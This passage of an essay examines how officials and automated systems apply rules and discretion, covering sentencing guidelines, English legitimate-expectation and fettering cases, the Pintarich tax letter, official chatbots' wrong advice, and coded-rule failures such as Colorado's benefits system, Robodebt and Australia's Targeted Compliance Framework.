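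An extreme approval rate can be a reason to review a judge's decisions. David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, approved all but four of 1,284 claims in fiscal 2010, and later pleaded guilty to taking money from a lawyer whose clients he approved. But in the 1980s the agency singled out judges with high approval rates for review, while judges who refused too many claims were under less threat. A federal court criticised the pressure this put on the judges with high approval rates.

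There is recent but messy evidence from child protection on whether the time of day affects officials' decisions. In a large county in the western United States, teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers read reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones to pursue. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared morning and afternoon sessions in about 12,000 records, each covering one child in one report. The average predicted risk was 11 on a scale of 1 to 20 in both sessions, but morning teams pursued 48% of the reports and afternoon teams 37%.

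This gap between the morning and afternoon teams looks like occasion noise, but the morning teams were not quite deciding alone, because they could see the predicted risk score. The score probably doesn't explain the gap, since Haim and Vaithianathan estimate that access to it slightly lowered the share pursued, if it had any effect. Differences in the reports may explain more. Afternoon teams saw more cases at both extremes of risk, and their reports came from a different mix of people.

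The county's records also let researchers compare the teams' decisions with later outcomes, which asylum data rarely allow. The decisions predicted poorly which children the county would remove from home within two years, and the score did better. But the law required the teams to judge the reported harm and any imminent danger, not the likelihood of removal, and the score did not use the new report. Some of the children whom the county never removed may have been safe because a caseworker visited.

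### A grid for every sentence

Federal criminal sentencing comes closest to an experiment on binding rules, because Congress imposed them on judges and the Supreme Court later loosened them. Before 1987 a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to the legal maximum. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study in which the same defendant would have received three years from one judge and twenty from another. In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines.

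The result was a grid, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). The judge assigns the crime one of 43 offence levels and places the defendant's record in one of six categories. Each of the 258 boxes gives a sentencing range in months. A robbery, for example, starts at level 20, which means 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record. Brandishing a gun adds five levels and raises the range to 57 to 71 months. At first, judges had to stay within the range unless they found a lawful ground to depart.

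The grid somewhat reduced the differences in sentencing between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith, whose research on 25 cities Yang cites, put the expected difference between two judges at 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) just before the guidelines and 11% (3.9 months) in the years after.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges, not juries, decided facts that could lengthen the sentence, such as whether the robber brandished the gun. The Court's remedy was to make the grid advisory. Two rulings in December 2007 told appeal courts to defer more to sentencing judges, and let those judges reject a guideline because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

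The Commission's public data leave out judges' names, so Yang matched them to other records. She tested whether courthouses assigned cases at random by checking whether defendants' age, sex, race, education and number of dependants were unrelated to the judge they drew. She dropped the courthouses that failed, which left 163 courthouses and 270,334 cases. For each period, she estimated how much more prison time a defendant received from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, after controlling for the offence and criminal record.

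| Period | Status of the guidelines | Extra months from a harsher judge | The same, without mandatory-minimum cases | Spread in judges' own below-range rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000–Apr 2003 | Mandatory | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003–Jan 2005 | Mandatory, with stricter review on appeal | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Jan 2005–Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Dec 2007–Sep 2009 | Advisory, with lighter review on appeal | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

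Differences between judges doubled from the first period to the last. Yang concluded that they had doubled since the guidelines became advisory, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the rules were at their strictest. Without cases that carry a mandatory minimum, a floor that Congress sets by statute, the final figure is almost the same as the one just before the ruling. The last column measures how far judges differed in going below the range without a prosecutor's request for leniency in return for a defendant's help. Those differences followed the law much more closely, narrowing when Congress tightened the rules and more than doubling after the Court relaxed them. Binding rules seem to have kept judges more consistent on the choice that the rules governed, while sentence length also depended on other things.

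The differences between judges generally grew in the years after *Booker*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within 30 cities by how far their sentences typically fell from the guideline minimum. The average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judge rose from 18.2 percentage points just after *Booker* to 27.6 in 2011–2017. The gap grew in 25 of the cities, though Law360 noted that judges in Oklahoma City moved closer together. Turnover is one likely reason for the overall increase. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014) found that judges appointed after *Booker* kept less closely to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system.

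Judges in some courthouses still give similar sentences. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared the median sentences of 873 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges' medians were identical in seven of 159 courthouses, within six months of each other in thirty more, and more than five years apart in five. Some of the judges had sentenced only about fifty people, so a run of unusual cases could explain part of the largest gaps.

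### Did the rules remove discretion or move it?

Kate Stith, a Yale law professor, thinks that counting differences between judges misses the main effect of the guidelines. In *The Arc of the Pendulum* (Stith, 2008), she argues that the mandatory system transferred power over sentences to prosecutors, and she calls that power "indecent". A prosecutor chooses the charge, which strongly influences the sentencing range. Because judges had to apply the range, a prosecutor could threaten a defendant with a severe one and offer a lighter charge in exchange for a guilty plea. Two judges might then impose identical sentences on two people who had done quite different things.

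The Commission had foreseen some of this and told judges to count relevant conduct even when the prosecutor had not charged it. *Booker Circumvention?* (Lynch, 2019) quotes Commission staff who say the purpose was to let judges correct for charging decisions. Stith argues that prosecutors kept their leverage anyway, because the threat of a full guideline sentence was so severe.

Yang's data partly support her. If prosecutors sought mandatory minimums evenly, judges who are randomly assigned cases would see about the same share of them. The shares differed, and the spread grew from 2.3 percentage points in the first period to 3.5 in the last. Prosecutors can add charges after they learn who the judge is, and Yang suggests that some did so to restrain lenient judges. Differences between districts were larger. A defendant in a district one standard deviation harsher than average received 7.8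 extra months even under the mandatory grid, and 11.3 by the end, though unrecorded differences between districts' cases may explain some of the gap.

This evidence shows that prosecutors produced inconsistency under both systems. It cannot show that the guidelines gave them the power to do so, because Yang's comparison starts in 2000, long after the grid was introduced. But Mrs Carter's form illustrates how guidelines could do this. An assessor who ticks a different box changes the score without changing the rule, so discretion under a binding rule is most valuable to whoever supplies the facts.

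In a 2010 Commission survey, Yang reports, 75% of judges said that advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% chose mandatory ones. Amy Baron-Evans and Stith defended the advisory system in "Booker Rules" (2012), partly because they thought many of the guidelines were unbalanced and poorly explained. If they are right, some of the new variation in sentences came from judges who had stopped following flawed guidelines.

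Greater freedom may also have increased bias. Yang (2015) found in *Free at Last?* that after *Booker*, Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants. Prosecutors also contributed to the disparity. Yang's 2013 paper cites research by Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, who found that they were more than twice as likely to bring a mandatory-minimum charge against a Black defendant as against a similar white one.

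In fiscal 2025, two decades after *Booker*, 51.5% of federal sentences were within the guideline range, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. Judges went below the range in about 25% of cases at a prosecutor's request or with a prosecutor's agreement, and in about 19% without either.

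## When does the law entitle a person to have a rule followed?

American federal judges may depart from the sentencing grid if they explain why. Officials with discretion often have less freedom than these judges once their office has told the public how it will decide. English courts developed much of the law on this through the idea of a legitimate expectation, which they then had to reconcile with an older duty to keep an open mind.

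### Promises, practices and policies

If a statute fixes the result, a person can rely on the statute and doesn't need a legitimate expectation. The doctrine matters where a statute says that an authority "may" do something and the authority lets people know how it will choose, through a promise, a regular practice or a policy. A promise must be clear and unqualified, and must come from someone who had, or appeared to have, the authority to make it. The person who obtained it must also have disclosed everything relevant. A practice must be settled enough for people to count on. The British tax authority accepted late claims for loss relief from Unilever for more than twenty years, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal held that it could not start enforcing the deadline without warning.

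Some expectations concern only the procedure officials will follow. The Hong Kong government had promised illegal immigrants from Macau that it would consider each case on its merits, but officials ordered the removal of one of them, Ng Yuen Shiu, without letting him explain why he should stay. In 1983 the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from Hong Kong, cancelled the order. Officials could not make another until he had a proper chance to put his case, but the ruling did not give him a right to stay.

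The Court of Appeal went further in 1999 in the case of Pamela Coughlan, who had been severely disabled in a road accident. Her health authority wanted long-term patients to move from their old hospital to a new unit, Mardon House, and assured them that they could live there "for as long as they chose". A few years after they moved, the authority decided to close the unit because of the cost. It offered to keep paying for Miss Coughlan's care but not to find her another permanent home. The court held that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. The authority had made a specific promise to a few people who had agreed to move because of it, and keeping it would only cost money.

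The court did not give everyone this much protection. An authority that changes a general policy usually only has to take the old one into account, and judges step in only if the result is irrational. If an authority promised to follow a procedure, judges decide for themselves whether it had a good enough reason not to. They also weigh fairness against the public interest themselves when an authority has promised a benefit to a few people, in a promise much like a contract. The administrative lawyers Paul Craig and Søren Schønberg objected that the term "abuse of power" does little to clarify how strong the public interest has to be. They preferred to ask whether breaking the promise was necessary for the authority's aim and whether it put too heavy a burden on the individual.

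An authority's promise cannot entitle anyone to something that a statute forbids. National security can also defeat an expectation, as it did in 1984, when civil servants at the intelligence agency GCHQ complained that the government had banned their unions without the usual consultation. A change of political judgment can defeat one too. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites the case of Geraldine Finucane, whose husband, a Belfast solicitor, was murdered by paramilitaries in 1989. The government promised a public inquiry and later decided against one. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted that she had a legitimate expectation but would not enforce it, because ministers had changed course in good faith and for genuine reasons of policy.

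### Policies that the applicant has never read

From at least 1991, the British Home Office's published policy was to release foreign prisoners awaiting deportation unless there was a reason to detain them. After bad publicity in April 2006, officials began applying a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), all nine justices of the UK Supreme Court agreed that this was unlawful, because the secret policy contradicted the published one and was close to a blanket ban on release. A majority also held that the Home Office had falsely imprisoned the two men who brought the case. The men were entitled to have the published policy applied, but they received only £1 each because the Home Office could and would have lawfully detained them under it anyway.

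The claimant in the UK Supreme Court's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015) gained more. Mr Mandalia, an Indian student, applied in February 2012 to extend his visa. The rules required him to prove that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement covered only 22 days, although the balance never fell below £11,018. The 43-page application form did not mention the 28-day requirement, which he could have found only by following the form's links to the rules and guidance. The immigration agency refused his application without asking him for anything more.

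His adviser then found an instruction that told caseworkers to request missing evidence, such as a bank statement missing from a series, before refusing an application. Mr Mandalia's statement was sheet 64, and sheets 62 and 63 later showed more than £11,000 in the account on each of the six missing days. The government argued that nothing can be missing from a series unless the applicant has sent in its first and last statements. Lord Wilson dismissed this as pedantry and pointed out that the instruction told caseworkers to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. The court cancelled the refusal and required a new decision.

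Lord Wilson thought it strained to say that Mr Mandalia had an expectation, since he had never heard of the instruction when the agency refused him. He based the right to have a policy applied on the related but separate principle that public bodies should deal with people straightforwardly and consistently, which an earlier judge had called "a requirement of good administration". He also confirmed that the courts decide for themselves what a policy means and need not accept the authority's reading just because it is reasonable.

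The caseworker had applied the 28-day rule exactly. Software that compared 22 with 28 and printed a refusal would have made the same mistake in every such case, because it would have contained only one of the agency's two rules.

### Is equal treatment a right of its own?

English law gives people no general right to consistency, though *Mandalia* might suggest otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that idea three years later, in a case about competition fines. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading had offered reduced fines to firms that admitted breaking competition law. TM Retail, one of these firms, asked what would happen if other firms appealed and won, and the office assured it that it would benefit too. Six other firms appealed and won, and the office repaid TM Retail. The tobacco company Gallaher had made the same kind of agreement and paid its fine, but had received no such assurance,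 and the office refused to repay it.

The Court of Appeal thought this difference in treatment unlawful, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *R (on the application of Gallaher Group Ltd and others)* (2018). It called consistency generally desirable "but not an absolute rule", and found no distinct principle of equal treatment in English administrative law. TM Retail had relied on its assurance and could probably have obtained permission for a late appeal if the office had broken it. Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk that others would win. Lord Briggs added that an authority may rationally choose not to repeat a mistake, even if this results in some unequal treatment.

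Lawyers still argue about what connects these cases. Some would divide the doctrine, because breaking a promise to Miss Coughlan seems a different wrong from failing to apply an instruction to Mr Mandalia. Farrah Ahmed and Adam Perry defend a single doctrine in *The Coherence of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations* (2014), arguing that a promise, a practice and a policy each contain a rule or make one applicable, and that a person has a legitimate expectation when such a rule binds the public body. On this view, the person need not have known about the rule. It would also explain why a single favour to one applicant, which is not a rule, gives the next applicant no entitlement.

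In *Reimagining the Trust Conception of Legitimate Expectations*, Vitale (2025) builds instead on the idea that the doctrine rests on public trust in government. That idea clearly fits the case of Miss Coughlan, who moved because she trusted a promise. It fits Mr Mandalia's case less directly, though other applicants would have good reason to distrust an agency that ignored its own instructions.

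### The duty to listen

An official can also break the law through what lawyers call fettering, which means applying a policy so rigidly that nobody ever exercises the discretion the law gave.

The leading English case is the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 statute allowed the Board of Trade to pay grants towards new industrial equipment, usually 20% of the cost. The Board decided not to pay grants on items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so a grant at the usual rate would have been worth at least £800,000.

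Lord Reid saw nothing wrong with such a precise threshold. He observed that a ministry with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy so exact that people could well call it a rule. But the ministry must always be willing to listen to anyone "with something new to say", though it need not hold a hearing. Officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen had put to them, so the company lost on this point.

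The duty to follow a policy is compatible with the duty not to fetter discretion because the duty to follow allows exceptions. Lord Dyson said in *Lumba* that a decision-maker must follow a published policy unless there are good reasons not to, and that the policy must not be so rigid that it removes the discretion. A good reason might be a fact about the applicant that the policy did not anticipate. A caseworker's dislike of the policy would not be enough, because it would apply equally to every other case. Sales adds that when an office wants to depart from a policy that favours someone, fairness may require it to hear from that person first. An official who wants to cancel Mrs Allen's home-help grant would therefore need a good reason, not just a hunch, and might first have to hear from her.

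Software that allows no exceptions can follow a policy perfectly and still fetter the authority's discretion. If an online form has no place for an unexpected fact, and nobody with the power to change the decision reads the applicant's letters, the authority has refused to listen. Sales suggests that courts may find automated systems unsuitable where a discretion calls for case-by-case judgement. He would more readily accept software that flags cases for an official who considers all the relevant information and has the authority and competence to change the result. But he also recognises that judges increasingly value consistent policies, and that software can help authorities keep to them.

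Lord Reid's test may be easier to satisfy, since it would arguably allow a council to let software decide routine applications as long as any new argument went to someone who could depart from the policy. Neither test helps a person when statute fixes the outcome. If Parliament has set the amount of a fine, for example, the official has no discretion for a policy to restrict.

### American, German and EU law

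The American counterpart takes its name from Joseph Accardi, whom the government wanted to deport in the early 1950s. Regulations let the Board of Immigration Appeals suspend his deportation and required it to use its own judgement. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had decided the matter beforehand by circulating a list of "unsavory characters" with his name on it. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General had to respect the regulations while they were in force, and gave Accardi a chance to prove his allegation, which he failed to do.

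The *Accardi* principle requires agencies to obey their own regulations. The regulation in Accardi's case guaranteed a decision by officials using their own judgement. By analogy, an agency could break the principle if its regulations required an official's judgement but its officials merely confirmed a computer's output. The principle is weaker for informal guidance. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Social Security Administration's internal claims manual did not bind the agency.

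German law comes closer to granting the right that English judges refused Gallaher. Under the doctrine of self-binding (*Selbstbindung der Verwaltung*), an authority that has regularly used its discretion in a certain way must treat the next similar case the same way. This duty rests on the constitutional guarantee of equality, and internal guidelines can bind the authority through such regular practice. The authority may change its practice for objective reasons if it does so for everyone, and it may depart from it in an unusual case. But under what German lawyers call "no equality in wrong", nobody can demand an unlawful benefit because somebody else received one.

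EU law recognises equal treatment and legitimate expectations as general principles. A person can rely on a legitimate expectation only if an authorised source gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission could not depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

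### The letter that nobody had decided to write

Australian courts protect expectations about procedure, but they do not hold an authority to a result just because someone expected it. Joseph Pintarich therefore had to argue that the tax office had already made a decision in his favour. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) records that he owed A$1,156,787.72 in November 2014, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, which it had discretion to do, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

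The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Mr Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to take to his bank. Mr Celantano's notes show that he wanted the tax paid while the office considered the interest. He then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it from another place without him reading it first. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest, although the sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone.

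The bank lent Mr Pintarich the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on the last day. Meanwhile, the tax office had kept sending statements that showed the interest as unpaid. When the accountant asked about this in February, Mr Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request. The office later refused to waive most of the interest and said it had issued the letter in error. In May 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest. Mr Pintarich argued that this decision was invalid because the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again.

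All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant what he had taken it to mean, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000. They accepted that people might see the outcome as unfair, but thought this kind of mismatch was unlikely to happen often. They also refused to hear new arguments based on contract and on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone going back on a statement that another person has relied on, because the office might have called different evidence if those arguments had been raised at trial.

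Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the idea of a human mind behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Kerr would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Mr Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, was handling the request and meant to send a letter about it. If he had dictated a letter, received a faulty version from a typist and signed it unread, the agency could not have claimed there was no decision. Kerr also pointed out that the bank might have lent money because of the letter.

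The majority's view has some merit, because the statute let officials waive this interest only if they were satisfied of certain things, and a badly chosen template is a poor reason to give up public money. But the test depends on what the officer was thinking, which the citizen cannot see. The mismatch may not have been very unusual either. Accountants Daily quotes a later statement that the system did not let the officer customise the text or the interest calculation. *‘It is a bad look’*, an article in an Australian tax journal, takes its title from a senior tax officer's description of the refusal to waive the interest. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it thought the prospects of success were too low.

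The majority accepted that their general test might not suit every issue. If courts applied it to every kind of decision, a fully automated approval would not be a decision, and an authority could disown it as soon as a person looked at the file. Some Australian statutes already treat a computer's decision as the agency's own, and Sales suggests that British courts could attribute whatever a system produces to the authority that chose to use it. The authority could still correct mistakes, but it would have to openly change its decision and answer for what people had done in the meantime.

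### Can people rely on an official chatbot?

Mr Pintarich at least had a letter about his own case, but most automated guidance is general, and people who rely on it usually have less protection. In "Automated Legal Guidance" (2020), the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined the Interactive Tax Assistant on the US tax authority's website. Users answer a series of questions and receive a plain answer about their taxes. They use the word "simplexity" for official explanations that make complicated law sound simple without changing the law. Blank and Osofsky found that the tool's answers sometimes departed from the law, either in the taxpayer's favour or to the taxpayer's disadvantage.

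A person who relies on an answer that is too generous still owes the tax and may owe a penalty. A federal statute cancels penalties that result from the tax authority's wrong written advice, but it refers to advice from an "officer or employee" in reply to a specific written request, so it is hard to apply to an online tool. A person who relies on an answer that is too strict pays too much and may never find out. Blank and Osofsky were especially concerned about people who cannot afford a professional adviser, because they depend most on the free tool.

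American courts are strict about wrong advice from humans too. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. Staff gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost six months of benefits. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, because only Congress can authorise payments from public funds. Someone who relied on a chatbot would face similar difficulties in English law. The answer would have to be clear and unqualified, the user would need to have disclosed all the relevant facts, and the authority would need the legal power to do what the chatbot had promised. New York's MyCity chatbot advised employers that they could take their workers' tips, but its advice could not make this lawful.

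Companies cannot use all of these defences. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for what it said and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Such compensation could also suit public bodies. An agency cannot set aside a statute because its chatbot misstated the law, but a legislature could let the agency cancel the penalty or repay what the person lost by believing the answer.

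### The applicants with 62 and 58 points

Suppose the home-help council is in England, a statute says it "may" pay grants, and its published policy sets the threshold at 60 points. Mr Brook, who scored 62, has a strong case. The council must apply its policy to him unless it can give a good reason not to, and he need not prove that he had read the policy or that Mrs Allen received the grant. A programmer's mistake in typing 65 instead of 60 would not be a good reason, and *Lumba* suggests that the council could not defend 65 as its real policy while publishing 60. A court would normally cancel the refusal and order a new decision rather than award the grant itself, but with an undisputed score of 62 the council would have little left to decide.

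Mrs Carter, with 58 points, cannot expect the grant under the policy, but she can insist that somebody consider her seizures, which are the kind of "something new" that Lord Reid had in mind. If software rejected her and no official would read her letter, the council fettered its discretion. If an official read the letter, considered it and still refused, she would probably lose. If Parliament had written the 60-point threshold into the statute, she would have no fettering argument and would need a hardship clause or a change in the law.

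Her position would differ again if the system had mistakenly sent her an award letter and she had turned down a room at her sister's because of it. The council could reply, following the reasoning of the *Pintarich* majority, that nobody had decided to give her the grant. In England she could argue that she had relied on a clear assurance made to her personally, much as Miss Coughlan did, and a judge would have to weigh that against the council's reasons for withdrawing the grant.

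## How do systems with written-out rules come to break them?

One of the simplest mistakes in a coded-rule system is a programmer typing 65 instead of 60. Many other mistakes happen before or after anyone writes code. Officials may misinterpret the statute, give programmers the wrong instructions, or fail to update the software when the law changes, and someone may enter the facts of a case incorrectly. Any of these mistakes can make the system break the rule, even if the code does what the programmer intended.

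### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004, Colorado began using a single computer system to decide who was entitled to food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any statute. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, which violated Colorado law. Citron relied on the state's own notes of software corrections, so the count excludes any incorrect rules that nobody had noticed.

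A system can break a written rule when part of the rule is left out of its code. Citron suggests that programmers may prefer yes-or-no questions because they are easy to code. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. There was no other way to apply, and caseworkers could not override the form.

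In Colorado, county caseworkers reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions. But a moderately complicated application could require 80 screens, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), and caseworkers had to copy data by hand from one interface to another. Someone doing that all day is unlikely to notice that an income limit has no basis in law. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of errors in processing food stamps. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an anti-poverty organisation, was still finding cases where the system had used out-of-date financial information or the wrong deadline for a reply.

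### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Colorado's programmers may have been rushed or careless. Several experiments have tested whether people trying to code a law faithfully produce the same program.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speeds during an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide for themselves whether a minute of speeding was one offence or dozens, and whether to allow the small margin that police officers usually allow. The researchers also asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they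 all said no, except for one who would have added an exception for herself.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into an online advice tool. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The provision lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans, though a court can cancel a student loan that would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so a tool should advise someone who owes both child support and a student loan about both.

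Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team. Some teams thought a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist remarked that this "doesn't seem right", but the team thought the text required it. The law students usually understood the provision, but the outlines they gave their partners often failed to specify what should happen when a user had several debts. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

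Most of the computer scientists asked users whether they would suffer "undue hardship". The law students saw that the phrase was vague, but five of the six mixed teams made it stricter so that it would be easier to code. Many replaced a court's phrase, a "minimal" standard of living, with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people above it. An applicant like Mrs Carter would do badly under such a tool, and the team that built it would believe they had only made the law clearer.

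Escher and colleagues warn against applying these results to large companies with long schedules and professional testing. Their participants were mostly students, and every team finished within four and a half hours. Fifteen teams are also too few to show whether adding a law student makes a difference. But the errors can't all have come from vague law, because the teams failed even on the part whose meaning nobody disputes.

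People who code the same law may produce more similar code if they agree on terms first. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained research assistants code parts of Australian copyright law separately. On average, their code was 4.27% similar. After a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, they coded some other sections, and the similarity rose to 57.64%, though part of the rise may have come from the change of sections. Gauntlet173, in *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about what appears to be the same experiment, objects to the similarity measure because two people can write different code for the same reading of a law. For example, one might treat "car in a park" as a single fact and the other as two.

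Different readings of a rule can change the outcome. Electoral law in New South Wales did not make clear which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same stage of a count. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) reports that the prose of the official specification contradicted the specification's outline of the program. The certified software used the faulty reading, which changed the result of a council election.

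### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, went wrong before anybody wrote code. Under the law, unemployment benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had records of yearly earnings, which were much easier to obtain. From 2015, the benefits agency divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If this did not match what the person had reported, and they could not explain the difference, the agency demanded money back.

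Suppose a man earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. He claims benefit only while he is out of work, and reports his income correctly. He earns $13,000 over the year, an average of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Correct cut in benefit | Cut under averaging |
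|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $1,000 | $500 | No benefit claimed | No benefit claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $500 | $0 | $200 |

Averaging gives him an income of $500 in fortnights when he had none. The agency therefore appears to have overpaid him by $200 thirteen times, and he receives a demand for $2,600 that he doesn't owe. The average would have been accurate if he had earned $500 every fortnight all year. So the method was least reliable for people who moved in and out of work, as many people on unemployment benefit do.

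Robodebt's software correctly carried out a test that the statute did not contain. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and might ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would not be consistent with the law. Witt and colleagues are therefore generous to the officials in saying that legal errors were "inadvertently" encoded in the system. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that an average alone could not prove a debt. By then the scheme had raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, and the judge called Robodebt a "massive failure in public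 administration".

### "Must" becomes "may"

Another Australian system applied the correct rule until Parliament changed it. Unemployed people in Australia must meet certain requirements to keep their benefits, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, someone who repeatedly failed to meet them entered a penalty zone. The first failure there cost one week's payment and the second two weeks'. After the third, the person lost the benefit for four weeks and had to apply for it again. Before each penalty, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the official recorded the failure, and after the third the software cancelled the payment.

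This matched the statute, which said that the payment "must" be cancelled in these circumstances. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was right for that person, who might, for instance, have missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the third failure. As a result, nobody used the new discretion, which is a clear example of fettering. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful in its 2025 investigation report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

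The employment department wrote the amendment believing it would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. Four days later, after a meeting, the department repeated that the bill would not change any processes, and there is no evidence that the agency asked anything further.

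The agencies' quality checks had little chance of finding the mistake. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, the instructions written for programmers, but nobody had changed those either. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law did not support, but both agencies believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Such checks compare a system with its designers' understanding of the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found a similar weakness in research on coded law, where earlier projects had mostly checked code against an agency's own software, a calculator or other code. None had graded it against independent records of real outcomes across different versions of a law.

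Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and told the Ombudsman in late November. While the department waited to stop them, the people losing their benefits bore the risk that it was wrong. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear in September 2023, but thought the department should have acted soon after the draft advice.

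The agencies made 985 unlawful decisions in all, affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of those people were First Nations, while First Nations people made up an average of 16% of those using the employment service. Some of the 964 might have lost their benefits even if an official had considered their circumstances. The department reviewed every case and by December 2025 had recommended immediate compensation in 651 of them. The Ombudsman found this process unfair too, because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to make up for the government's mistake.

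The missing discretion was one of several faults in the system. Programmers had already fixed two errors that kept people in the penalty zone too long, but the fixes caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government has since set aside A$44 million to fix known problems, most of it for human decision-makers.

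### The reason that nobody typed in

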